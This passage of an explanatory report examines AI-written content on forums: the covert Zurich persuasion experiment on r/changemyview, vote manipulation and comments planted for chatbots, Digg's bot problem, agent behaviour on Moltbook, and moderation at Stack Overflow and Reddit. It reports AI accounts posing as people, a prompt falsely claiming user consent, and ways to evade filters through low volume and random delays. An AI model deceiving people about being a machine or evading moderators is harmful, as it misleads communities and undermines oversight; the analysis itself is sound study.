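The age, history and internet connections of the 21 banned accounts are more likely than their writing to have alerted the filter. The researchers assigned the conditions by post, and all the accounts seem to have used the same writing system, so the banned and surviving accounts should have sounded much alike. Members reading a thread see little of that account information, so they were judging the comments, which looked fine.

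The shadow-banning of 21 of the 34 AI accounts doesn't measure how well Reddit's filter separates AI accounts from people, because Reddit hasn't published how often it shadow-bans new accounts that belong to real people. That rate would be close to normal if the filter removed half of all newcomers who started arguing about politics on their first day, but impressive if it removed only one in a hundred.

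The 13 surviving accounts were also easy to overlook. By the researchers' count, they together made 10 to 15 posts a day, at most about 0.2% of the forum's daily average of 7,000. An operator who wanted to dominate discussions would have to post far more, giving members and the filter more to notice. But an operator content with a few respected accounts could, like the researchers, open more accounts than needed and continue with the ones that survived.

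*Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent live test in which the researchers' AI system held 104 conversations with forum users without an observed account suspension.

### Objections and aftermath

The moderators mainly complained that nobody had asked the community. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators would have refused permission. They also objected to the false identities and to the profiling of people who had not agreed to it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* found that one prompt falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent. According to the moderators, the researchers had also switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalized ones without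 going back to the university's ethics commission.

The researchers replied that members had to be unaware for the test to resemble real manipulation, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The company also banned the remaining accounts. The researchers then apologized, agreed not to publish and stopped using the data.

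That outcome limits what outsiders can check. They can read the archived comments, but they can't recalculate the rates of 18%, 17% and 9% from them because the archive doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to.

The discovery also hurt members who had done nothing wrong. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Her worry applies to reputation systems in general. Once members know that 13 well-regarded accounts were fake, a good record is weaker evidence that any other account belongs to a real person.

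### Other evidence on persuasion

Laboratory experiments make the high delta rates easier to believe. The Zurich researchers' draft cites earlier studies in which language models matched or surpassed people at persuasion. Christian Tarsney, a senior research fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding agrees with laboratory results. In one such experiment, about a quarter of people who believed in conspiracy theories lost faith in those beliefs after three exchanges with an AI. Much stronger models have since replaced the 2024 models that the Zurich accounts used.

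Many earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed. Members of r/changemyview didn't know, so in that respect the Zurich experiment came closer to real manipulation.

The forum was still an unusually favourable place to persuade people. The Zurich accounts hid that they were machines, but they argued openly with people who had asked for counterarguments. Most people on other forums haven't asked for them, so an account that slips political hints into threads about cooking or computer repair may change few minds, however good its reputation. The Zurich researchers didn't measure the effect on people who only read the threads, or check whether posters who awarded a delta still held their new view a month later.

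An operator can also benefit from a reputation without persuading anyone, because helpful comments about computer repair earn karma and the privileges that come with it, just as political arguments do.

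## What happens to votes and karma when many voters are machines?

Nine fake votes can raise a new post's ranking as much as 900 real votes raise a popular post's, so machines don't have to outnumber people to distort what a community reads. What happens when they do outnumber people is less clear. The two main cases are both from 2026. Digg, a link-sharing site, relaunched in January and closed in March, blaming bots. Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks without a person directing each step.

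### Why the first votes count most

Reddit published its ranking code until 2017. The "hot" order for posts used the score

$$\text{hot} = \log_{10}(v) + \frac{t}{45{,}000}$$

where $v$ is upvotes minus downvotes, for a post with more upvotes than downvotes, and $t$ is the time of posting in seconds after a fixed date. A post's score doesn't fall as it ages. Old posts sink because newer ones start with a higher $t$.

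The logarithm rises by 1 each time the number of votes grows tenfold, and the time term rises by 1 every 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours). The first ten votes therefore lift a post as much as the next ninety, or as much as being 12.5 hours newer.

A Reddit post starts with one vote, its author's own. Suppose an operator adds five more from other accounts:

| Net votes before | Net votes after | Equivalent head start |
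|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9.7 hours |
| 10 | 15 | 2.2 hours |
| 100 | 105 | 16 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | 1.6 minutes |

Fake downvotes have the reverse effect. Five of them would take a rival post from 6 votes to 1 and set it back by the same 9.7 hours.

Reddit's current formula isn't public and may differ, but Hacker News's published formula has a similar weakness because it divides points by a power of age. Five extra votes raise the score of a post with 10 points by roughly half but hardly change the score of a post with 1,000.

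Fake votes can also attract real ones. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 randomized experiment by Lev Muchnik and colleagues, in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. A platform can remove the fake votes later, but the post keeps the real votes they attracted.

### Posts planted for chatbots

Vote manipulators used to care mainly about influencing a forum's own readers. Now they can also reach chatbot users, because some chatbots search forums and quote what they find. A mattress company could praise its own product in a quiet thread, add a few votes, and hope that a chatbot repeats the praise to people who never visit the forum.

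Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, measured how much votes matter to Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool, which retrieves posts and comments from across the site and combines them into a single reply with quotations. They turned real posts from 20 advice communities into 10,000 short questions and submitted each three times. They then compared the comments the tool selected with others in the same threads.

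The typical comment that the tool selected had a higher score than 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the typical comment it did not select. A rise of one standard deviation in a comment's score rank multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88, which would turn a 5% chance into about 13%. Selected comments were also posted earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest.

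These ranks are relative to the thread, so a planted comment doesn't need many votes. If a thread has ten comments with one or two points each, three fake votes will put any of them at the top. The tool also favoured formal, directive writing over personal experience, and language models produce that style easily. The author's karma had no statistically significant association with selection, which suggests that someone could plant a comment without a long-established account.

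Goyal and colleagues studied ordinary comments, so their results show what someone planting comments could gain but not how many people are trying. High-scoring comments may also be better answers, although the link with score held up when the researchers tested its sensitivity to unmeasured differences in quality.

A single planted comment would probably reach few people. When the researchers repeated a question, the tool retrieved exactly the same posts only 42% of the time for the larger communities and 25% for the smaller ones. The most frequently used 1% of source posts appeared in about 5% of answers or fewer. To reach more people, someone would have to target a particular question or post many comments, which is easy with a language model.

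Comments planted on Reddit may affect answers from Reddit's own tool much more than those from other chatbots. The researchers put 1,000 of the questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, with web search available. Only 18 of the 4,932 citations (0.4%) were to Reddit, far fewer than to official and medical sites. Both models are now old, and newer ones may cite forums more often.

### Digg's relaunch and closure

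Digg launched in 2004 as a site where users submitted links and voted on them, and it became hugely popular before fading. In March 2025, its founder, Kevin Rose, and the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian announced that they had bought it back, and it opened to the public in January 2026. The company expected bots. According to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, it planned to combine AI with "multiple verification cues", and it considered asking people to prove they owned a product before joining certain communities.

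Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote in a closing letter that spammers immediately noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. They wanted to rank higher in search results, so they had little need of Digg's readers, much like someone who plants comments for a chatbot to read. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell wrote that it still couldn't trust the votes and comments on the site. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) reported that by March 13 the letter had replaced the site.

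Digg also gave commercial reasons. According to the Daily Dot, the company wrote on X, "We just haven't found the right product-market fit yet", meaning that it hadn't built something enough people wanted. On the product-launch site Product Hunt, Chris Messina quoted another part of the letter: "Network effects aren't just a moat, they're a wall." A forum is more useful when more people are on it, so members have little reason to leave a busy one for an empty one. Mezzell called competing as an alternative to the established sites "a race we were never going to win".

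The quoted parts of the letter don't give the number of real users, the share of votes that came from bots, or the number of people banned by mistake. Tens of thousands of fake accounts would be a nuisance on a site with millions of active members but could overwhelm one with a few thousand.

Digg's bots and its lack of users probably made each other worse. Ten fake votes are a third of the total if 20 people vote on a post, but only 0.5% if 2,000 people do. Digg was vulnerable because it had as few users as a new site but a web address that spammers already valued. Its closure is good evidence that a small site with open voting can't assume its votes are real, but much weaker evidence that bots alone could close a site that people already liked. Reddit also has plenty of bots, and it stayed open.

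Digg returned in May 2026 as a site that collects AI news. It follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, chosen based on who follows whom on X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. The redesign fits both explanations for the closure. Because the new site relies on people who already have a reputation elsewhere, opening a thousand new accounts on Digg would no longer help a spammer. The site also doesn't have to persuade a community to move from Reddit.

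### Moltbook, a forum of agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 with the same basic design as Reddit, including topic communities, upvotes, downvotes and karma. People set up the AI agents that post there and can read what they write. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that activates each one at intervals. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading the feed and deciding whether to comment or post.

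Agents on Moltbook do vote, but mostly on posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days and found that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, while 46% of posts had at least one. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until October and found that 86% of posts with at least one comment also had an upvote.

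Machine voters almost never downvote. Of the 13.5 million votes that De Marzo and colleagues counted, 0.31% were downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 10–20% is typical on Reddit. Without downvotes, a score separates popular posts from ignored ones but can't show that many readers thought a popular post was wrong. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automated classifier to find the ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments. Those accounts had collected 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

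Upvotes also increase more slowly with comments on Moltbook than on Reddit. A post with ten times as many comments as another has, on average, about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit but only about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including downvotes and the post author's standing, but the cause is still unknown.

### Who held the karma

Karma on Moltbook was extremely concentrated. The usual measure of concentration is the *Gini coefficient*, the average gap between two accounts divided by twice the average karma. For $n$ accounts with karma $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$,

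$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient for karma is 0 when every account has the same karma and close to 1 when one account has everything. If ten accounts out of 100 share all the karma equally and the other 90 have none, it is 0.90. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 0.935 for Moltbook (0.966 in one passage). A coefficient of 0.935 would result if about 6.5% of agents shared all the karma equally.

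A high Gini coefficient can be reasonable, since members who write most of the good answers should have most of the karma. On Moltbook, however, karma had almost no linear relationship with an agent's total number of posts and comments (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect relationship).

The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points and only four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so its four posts could have earned about 31,000 points at most. Comments or deleted posts might explain some of the difference, but Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top accounts did not earn their karma by participating.

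### Four accounts and a third of the comments

A few accounts also wrote much of the discussion. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of comments in data from the first two weeks, nearly all of them on February 5. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, so the same operator probably ran them all. Their share of comments later fell to 0.5%.

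The 32.4% may not hold for the whole site. Li's data contain about 450,000 comments, whereas Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) collected 3.9 million from nearly the same period for *Behind the Prompt*. If Li's data include every comment by the four accounts, those accounts wrote only about 3% of the larger total. If Li missed most of their comments, the true share could be far higher. De Marzo and colleagues' longer record does support the general picture of flooding. Spam bots had flooded 0.8% of posts, and these posts held about half of all the comments in that record.

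Li noticed the four accounts because of their volume and timing. Their wording would not have given them away. Comments by the same account had an average similarity score of 0.16, compared with 0.26 for ordinary agents (higher means more similar), so a filter for repeated phrases would have been more likely to flag the ordinary agents. An operator can hide volume and timing by posting less and adding random delays, as the Zurich researchers did on r/changemyview.

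### What the agents were told to do

The lack of votes on comments probably reflects Moltbook's instructions more than agents' judgments of one another's writing. A reference document advised agents to upvote good posts, but the checklist, which included commenting, had no voting step until about March 1. The new version added an instruction to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy".

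The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat this as evidence that agents carry out explicit steps and ignore general advice. The evidence for voting is weak because they had only four days of data after the change, Moltbook rewrote other parts of the checklist at the same time, and the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly.

Firm limits had a clearer effect. In February, Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average first-day activity fell from 33 actions to four. It may therefore be easier for a forum to slow agents down than to get them to help with moderation.

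### How much people steered the agents

Some of the behaviour on Moltbook came from people. Li tried to measure how much by looking at the timing of posts. An agent following a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, and prompts from a person should make those intervals less even. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean. Equal gaps give 0, and higher values mean less regular posting.

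Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous.

Irregular timing doesn't have to come from a person, though. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents and attributed it to scripts that send bursts of posts and comments, often less than a second apart. Li's test could class many such scripts as human-influenced.

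*Behind the Prompt* objects more generally that a person could have privately instructed an agent to write any post the agent might have written on its own, so an outsider can't tell from one post who decided what it would say. Li's percentages are reasonable evidence that many agents did more than follow a regular schedule, but they aren't a reliable count of the agents that people steered.

Even the number of people involved is uncertain. Li reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human operators behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. But *Form Without Function* found that nearly every linked X account controlled only one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

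The two findings can both be accurate, but the conclusion about bot farms doesn't follow. Only about 12% of registered agents ever posted or commented. The typical linked X account had no followers, and 98.8% still had the default profile picture. Because one person can open many X accounts for free, linking an agent to one is poor evidence that a separate person is behind it.

### Agents rarely object

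Agents on Moltbook also challenge one another's judgements less than people do. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared Moltbook with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board used by people, using threads that open by judging someone who isn't taking part, such as a former partner or another agent. Among threads with at least one relevant reply, someone challenged the judgement in 65.1% on PTT but only 21.3% on Moltbook. When an early reply agreed with the opening post, nobody later objected in 44.7% of threads on PTT, compared with 83.6% on Moltbook.

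The first reply was a challenge in 26.0% of PTT threads and 6.6% of Moltbook threads, so PTT's longer threads, which give people more chances to object, do not fully explain the gap.

The sample has only 61 agent threads, and the two forums differ in language and subject. About half the PTT threads came from a board about relationships. A language model labelled the replies and sometimes disagreed with human readers. After Hua and colleagues corrected for its errors in several ways, challenges were still 1.5 to 3.6 times as common in the human threads. The direction of the difference therefore seems fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

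Zerhoudi and colleagues report much less disagreement, classing only 0.01% of the links between messages as conflicts. That figure is hard to reconcile with the threads that Hua and colleagues studied, where about 10% of relevant agent replies were challenges before correction. Those threads all began with a judgement that others could dispute, which explains some of the gap. The classifier that produced the 0.01% figure was trained on human debates, so it may also have missed the way agents disagree.

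The agents may be following the first reply, or they may have reached the same judgement separately because their models are similar. Either way, their votes would lack the independence that makes a majority reliable.

### What carries over to mixed communities

Moltbook can't show how many machine voters a human community could absorb, because it has no separate group of human voters who could outvote the agents or might change their habits once agents joined.

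It does show that agents can add many comments while casting few votes on them. On a forum that people and agents share, that could make manipulation easier even if the agents took no part in it. Suppose people cast 500 votes a day on 200 comments, an average of 2.5 each. If agents add 800 comments and no votes, the average falls to 0.5. More comments then have scores near zero, where a few fake votes make the most difference.

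*Behind the Prompt* comes closest to testing a mixed pool of voters. The researchers trained a model on agents' upvotes and measured how well it predicted other upvotes. They started with data from agents that had stronger credentials, such as a verified email address and more karma, then gradually replaced it with data from agents that had weaker ones. When shown an upvoted item and one without an upvote, the original model ranked the upvoted item higher about 64% of the time. This fell to 59% when half the data came from the weaker group, still above the 50% expected from guessing. The voters with stronger credentials were also agents, so the result may not apply to people.

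Moltbook's low voting rates are also weak evidence of how much a manipulator's accounts would vote on a human forum. A language model determines when a typical Moltbook agent votes, but a manipulator can have an ordinary script cast every vote and use the language model only to write the comments that make the accounts look human.

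## What do volunteer moderators catch, and what does it cost?

Volunteer moderators catch a good deal of careless AI writing, especially when one account posts a lot of it, but nobody knows how much they miss. They take far longer to check a post than a chatbot takes to generate it, and they sometimes ban people who wrote every word themselves.

### The signs moderators look for

In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Together, the moderators oversaw more than 100 communities, the largest with over 32 million members. The researchers recruited from communities that restricted AI content, so the interviews mostly reflect the views of people who already saw it as a problem.

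Twelve of the 15 moderators looked for patterns in the content. AI-written answers tended to repeat a point, hedge more than a person would, or miss the question. The researchers left out the specific giveaways to avoid helping anyone evade them. Four moderators relied on their community's habits. On r/AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history, regulars share a way of explaining the past to non-specialists, and a stiff, formal answer stands out. Four looked for factual errors. A moderator of the art forum r/museum would be suspicious of a sixteenth-century French painter nobody had heard of.

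Six moderators also checked the account behind a post. A short history can point to a spammer, as it did before ChatGPT, and so can an abrupt change in writing style. On r/changemyview, suspicious posts often read very differently from the same user's replies to other members.

Some of these signs have probably weakened since 2023, because newer models repeat themselves less and make fewer mistakes. Moderators can also spot a member who starts pasting in a chatbot's answers by the change in voice, which doesn't depend on the model's faults. But they need some of the member's own writing for comparison, so this method doesn't work on an account that software has run from the start.

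Most of the moderators used some automated help, and six had pasted posts into AI detectors. They generally treated the result as one clue among several. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a fiction forum, found that one detector flagged every poem as AI-written. On r/changemyview, moderators tried to talk to the user before deciding.

### What gets past them

Most of the moderators were confident in their methods, but Lloyd and colleagues didn't test how accurate those methods were. Moderators rarely find out whether AI wrote a post. If a banned user doesn't appeal, the ban looks correct, and moderators have no reason to check an AI-written comment that looks like any other.

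The University of Zurich experiment provides a rare check on moderators' confidence. Two of the 15 moderators came from r/changemyview. Neither was very concerned about AI, and one said that trolls were easy to spot there anyway. The Zurich accounts began posting just over a year later, and the moderation team didn't learn of them until the researchers came forward. Careful accounts that post rarely are hard to detect, but a patient manipulator could take the same precautions.

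Moderators had more success with operations that were large or clumsy. An r/AskHistorians moderator described a bot attack using ChatGPT that Reddit's staff stopped after the moderation team reported it. An r/news moderator described a more sophisticated attempt to sway a story with accounts that had built up karma through automated comments. On r/CryptoCurrency, promoters posted AI-written advertisements disguised as independent research. These are only the cases that moderators noticed, so they don't show what share of such operations succeeds.

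Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who also moderates r/AskHistorians, thinks volunteers have a large effect overall. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, puts AI-generated content at around 5% on Reddit and as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and gives moderation as one reason for the gap. That is plausible, but people also use LinkedIn to promote themselves to employers and clients, which may give them more reason to post polished text that they didn't write.

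### Minutes against seconds

An r/AskHistorians moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that people can post AI-written answers very quickly, while judging them is "a lot slower". The moderator has to read the whole answer, and AI-written answers tend to be long.

Suppose a chatbot writes a 400-word answer in ten seconds, and a moderator needs five minutes to read it, check a citation and look through the author's history. Checking the answer takes 30 times as long as writing it, so an operator who generates 100 answers in about 17 minutes gives moderators more than eight hours of work.

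The time moderators spend per correct removal also depends on what share of the posts they check are machine-written. If half are, a moderator spends ten minutes per AI post found. If one in ten is, that rises to 50 minutes, and if one in fifty is, to more than four hours. Members can reduce this time by reporting only posts with strong signs of AI, rather than every tidy paragraph.

Moderators can save time by judging accounts instead of posts. If one account posts 100 answers, they may need to read only three or four before removing the rest. They can't do this if an operator spreads the answers over 100 accounts.

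Only three of the 15 moderators said AI had added to their workload, so the burden in 2023 was uneven. A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency said the problem had eased since the start of that year. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, said AI content was far from the most common reason for removing a post but was the most threatening. Gilbert's account from 2026 is gloomier, because her team used to spend its time judging whether an answer showed expertise and now also has to judge whether a person wrote it.

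### Stack Overflow's ban

Within days of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow users were posting thousands of chatbot answers, and someone who knew the subject had to read each one closely to find the mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content*. If checking each answer took five minutes, 3,000 answers would take 250 hours, or more than ten hours for each of the 24 moderators active in mid-2023. In December 2022 the site banned ChatGPT answers, which let moderators remove them without working out whether they were correct. Members strongly supported the ban, and its announcement had a score of 3,677 by the following June.

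The company that runs the site then decided moderators were punishing too many innocent people. On May 29, 2023, it privately told moderators across the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, to stop suspending users for AI content in nearly all cases. Under the instruction, which Stack Exchange (2023) published two months later, the only acceptable evidence was an admission the author had freely given. Text that obviously came straight from a chatbot, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission. Moderators could not use writing style, answer timing or detector scores as evidence. They could still suspend people who repeatedly posted bad answers, as long as they gave poor quality as the reason.

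The company had tested detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed, and the detectors wrongly flagged 32% of them. Even when two detectors had to agree, they wrongly flagged about 12%. The instruction doesn't include the score at which a post counted as flagged, and a stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms.

It also compared AI-related suspensions with participation by country. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions as their share of activity would predict, users in Bangladesh 2.7 times, users in India 1.75 times and users in the United States 0.6 times. Relative to their activity, users in Pakistan were therefore suspended six times as often as Americans. The company blamed detectors that mistake non-native speakers' English for a chatbot's.

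Members suggested another explanation, that people in some countries used ChatGPT more. In the company's developer survey that year, India had the highest share of respondents who used AI tools or planned to, at 83.6%, but that doesn't show how many pasted chatbot answers into Stack Overflow. The country figures are a good reason to investigate bias, but they can't separate it from real differences in behaviour.

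The claim about newcomers came from Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community. He told DevClass that the use of detectors coincided with a "dramatic upswing" in suspensions of people who had contributed little or nothing before, including some whose questions and answers were original. Moderators have little or no earlier writing from such people to compare. But someone posting chatbot answers in bulk would also use new accounts, so the increase alone doesn't show that the suspensions were wrong.

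### The moderators' reply

Moderators answered that the company had measured the wrong thing. Zoe, a Stack Overflow moderator in Norway, told DevClass that moderators already knew detectors were unreliable and mostly relied on patterns of user behaviour combined with other techniques. She said the company had shown that detectors made mistakes, but not that the suspensions were wrong.

That is a strong objection. A detector's 32% false positive rate on ordinary posts is weak evidence about a moderator who suspends someone only after finding several other signs. The company's partial answer was that people had learned what AI writing "sounds like" partly from detector results. If so, even a moderator who never used a detector could instinctively repeat its mistakes.

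Stack Overflow later gave moderators better evidence. It saves drafts as people type, so it could see who wrote an answer gradually and who pasted in a large block of text. Pasting jumped after ChatGPT's release and returned to its earlier level by about May 2023, but suspensions did not fall as quickly. Staff who reviewed appeals also found an unusually large number of suspensions whose reason they could not confirm.

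These findings suggest that moderators were making more mistakes as chatbot answers became less common, as one would expect if they kept relying on the same signs when most answers were written by people. But a person can retype a chatbot's answer or paste it in pieces, and suspended users who appeal are more likely to be innocent than those who don't. Failure to confirm a suspension also doesn't prove that the person wrote the answer. Neither side published the share of suspended users who had not used AI, which would have settled the argument.

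A high reputation didn't protect people from suspicion. One member who opposed the new policy knew of at least one user with more than 10,000 reputation points whom moderators had suspended for AI-written answers. The member didn't name the user, so outsiders can't check the case. A score of 10,000 is well short of the top of the rankings, but it gives users access to some moderation tools, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*. If the suspension was correct, someone who had earned some of the moderators' powers was posting the content that moderators were trying to remove.

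### The strike and the settlement

On June 5, 2023, moderators across the network went on strike. They objected to the new standard of evidence, and to how the company had imposed it without consulting them and described it more mildly in public than in private. By Zoe's count, 15 of Stack Overflow's 24 active moderators took part.

The company called the strikers a small minority, putting them at 11% of the network's moderators and later at 22%. By June 9, more than 100 of the 538 official moderators had signed the strikers' open letter, roughly matching the second figure. But Mithical, a moderator who helped write the letter, told IT Brew that the signatories included most of the busiest teams. When a few people do most of the work, a site can lose much of its moderation even if nearly 80% of its moderators stay.

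The strike also showed how much the volunteers had been catching. They switched off SmokeDetector, a program they ran to find spam and flag it for removal. On Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, it had usually got rid of spam within five minutes. During the strike, according to Mithical, spam often stayed up on the network for half an hour or more.

The two sides reached an agreement on August 2. Stack Exchange withdrew the May instruction, and Beaudette apologized to moderators who had read it as an accusation of racism. Under the interim policy that replaced it, a moderator could act on one "strong" sign of AI writing or on several "weak" ones. Moderators didn't have to file their reasons each time but had to give them if the company asked. The company also agreed to warn people about the ban when they pasted text into the answer box.

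The list of signs remained secret at the moderators' request, since anyone who knew the signs could avoid them. One moderator called them common sense and said that little had changed apart from the length of suspensions. Secrecy probably makes evasion harder, but it also prevents outsiders from testing whether the signs work. The settlement therefore restored the moderators' authority without establishing how accurate they were.

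### What the ban did to the site

*Unraveling the Impact*, published in Information Systems Research, compared Stack Overflow with r/AskProgramming, a Reddit forum without a ban on ChatGPT answers, before and after Stack Overflow introduced its ban in December 2022. The method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change on the Reddit forum from the change on Stack Overflow. If answers grew by 20 words on Stack Overflow and five on the Reddit forum, the estimated effect of the ban would be 15 words.

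After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone compared with those on Reddit, and they received more upvotes. The wording of questions didn't change noticeably. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and a supplementary analysis found fewer first-time contributors. On this evidence, the ban improved the average answer but made the site less welcoming or useful to newcomers.

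The fall in posting is hard to attribute to the ban, because ChatGPT had come out only days earlier and many programmers could now ask it instead of the forum. Other research that Lloyd and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT's release reduced activity on Stack Exchange sites but not in comparable Reddit communities. If that is right, Stack Overflow would have declined relative to r/AskProgramming even without a ban. The decline also continued for years. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 108,563 new questions in November 2022 and 25,566 in December 2024, a drop of more than three quarters.

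The study's result on quality has more support. The researchers found similar effects when Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT at a different time and for unrelated reasons. In their experiment with 440 people, contributors made more effort to show what they knew when a site restricted AI content, which fits the longer and more complex answers. Upvotes are weaker evidence of quality, since readers with fewer answers to choose from may give each one more votes.

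### People accused of being machines

Gilbert writes that her team on r/AskHistorians has banned real people it took for bots and has wrongly told others that they used AI. Being wrongly accused is upsetting, and she has seen people leave afterwards, even though the forum allows some uses of AI and has an appeals process. Counts of corrected mistakes don't include those who leave without appealing.

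Members also accuse one another, and more often than before. They rarely accuse the AI-powered bots that do post on r/AskHistorians. The accused are often real experts, including a famous historian who had taken part in the forum for years. Gilbert says that people learning English, especially in former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities are accused disproportionately often. Stack Exchange suspected a similar pattern in its suspensions. The pattern may arise because readers associate careful, formal English with chatbots, and many people learn to write that way at school.

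Moderators need members to report suspected AI content privately, not to accuse each other in public. Seven of the moderators in the 2023 interviews relied on members to help find AI content, and one from r/news called users "the first line of defense". The r/AskHistorians team removes every public accusation, and a moderator of a political forum treated them as incivility. Hacker News discourages them, as it discourages calling somebody a shill or a troll. A private report harms a wrongly suspected member only if a moderator agrees with it.

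Caution about banning users also leaves suspected AI posts up for longer. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said the team sometimes had to watch a user for a while before banning them, because it didn't want to punish someone who hadn't used ChatGPT. Gilbert points out that Reddit's voting favours early answers, since they have longer to collect votes. A historian may spend an evening on a reply, and by then an AI-written answer that a moderator is still investigating could be at the top of the thread.

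Moderators can avoid some accusations by removing bad answers without deciding who wrote them. The r/AskHistorians team deletes anything that isn't detailed and comprehensive, including jokes, bare links and one-line replies, and the company behind Stack Overflow recommended a similar approach in 2023. This works for poor AI answers but doesn't help a community that objects to good ones too. Ten of the 15 interviewed moderators said their communities existed for people to share what people had made.

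### Stricter and narrower rules

In 2025, the Hacker News moderator dang was reluctant to add a rule against generated comments to the site's written guidelines, partly because they already implied the ban, and partly because the area was changing quickly and members were handling it well. By March 2026, the site had added a broad rule telling members not to post "generated comments or AI-edited comments".

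The Hacker News rule also covers AI-edited comments, which spares moderators from judging how much of a comment is the poster's own. An r/changemyview moderator was willing to accept AI-assisted writing if it was "sufficiently" the poster's own words, but two moderators could easily disagree about what is sufficient. An r/AskHistorians moderator saw no problem with an expert who wrote an answer in German and had ChatGPT translate it. The Hacker News rule, read literally, would exclude that expert's answer.

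Some Hacker News members made the same objection when the rule was announced, saying that AI helped them turn rambling thoughts into something readable. Others replied that they would rather read the rambling version. They argued mainly that readers put effort into a comment because they assume its writer did too.

A rule this broad depends mostly on members' willingness to follow it, since nobody can reliably detect a lightly edited sentence. Even so, seven of the moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed said AI content had decreased after their communities adopted rules, although the researchers didn't check this against data. The r/explainlikeimfive moderator said bots "obviously don't read rules," so the rules probably worked on people who hadn't realised that others minded.

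English Wikipedia has a much narrower rule. Deleting an article there can take a week of discussion, but since August 2025 administrators have been able to delete a page at once under criterion G15 if a language model evidently wrote it and no person properly reviewed it. They look for mistakes that any careful reader would have removed, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user, references to works that don't exist, or citations unrelated to the subject.

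Wikipedia's rule resembles the standard that the company behind Stack Overflow tried to impose in 2023, which accepted leftover chatbot text as an admission of AI use. That standard was unpopular because it was meant to replace nearly every other kind of evidence. Wikipedia's rule adds to the existing methods, so editors can still take a doubtful page through the slower process. An administrator can check in a minute or two whether a cited book exists, and is unlikely to treat a careful writer unfairly. But an operator can avoid the rule by deleting the chatbot's opening line and checking the references, and better models make fewer of these mistakes.

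### Giving the work to another model

Reddit hopes to save moderators time with Rules Hub, its AI tool for enforcing the intent of a community's rules. Moderators can test a rule on old posts before turning it on, and can check the reasons for the tool's decisions in its logs. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that moderators from more than 700 communities had tested it by August. At that point it was available to new communities. Reddit planned a wider release later in the year, but said the tool wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

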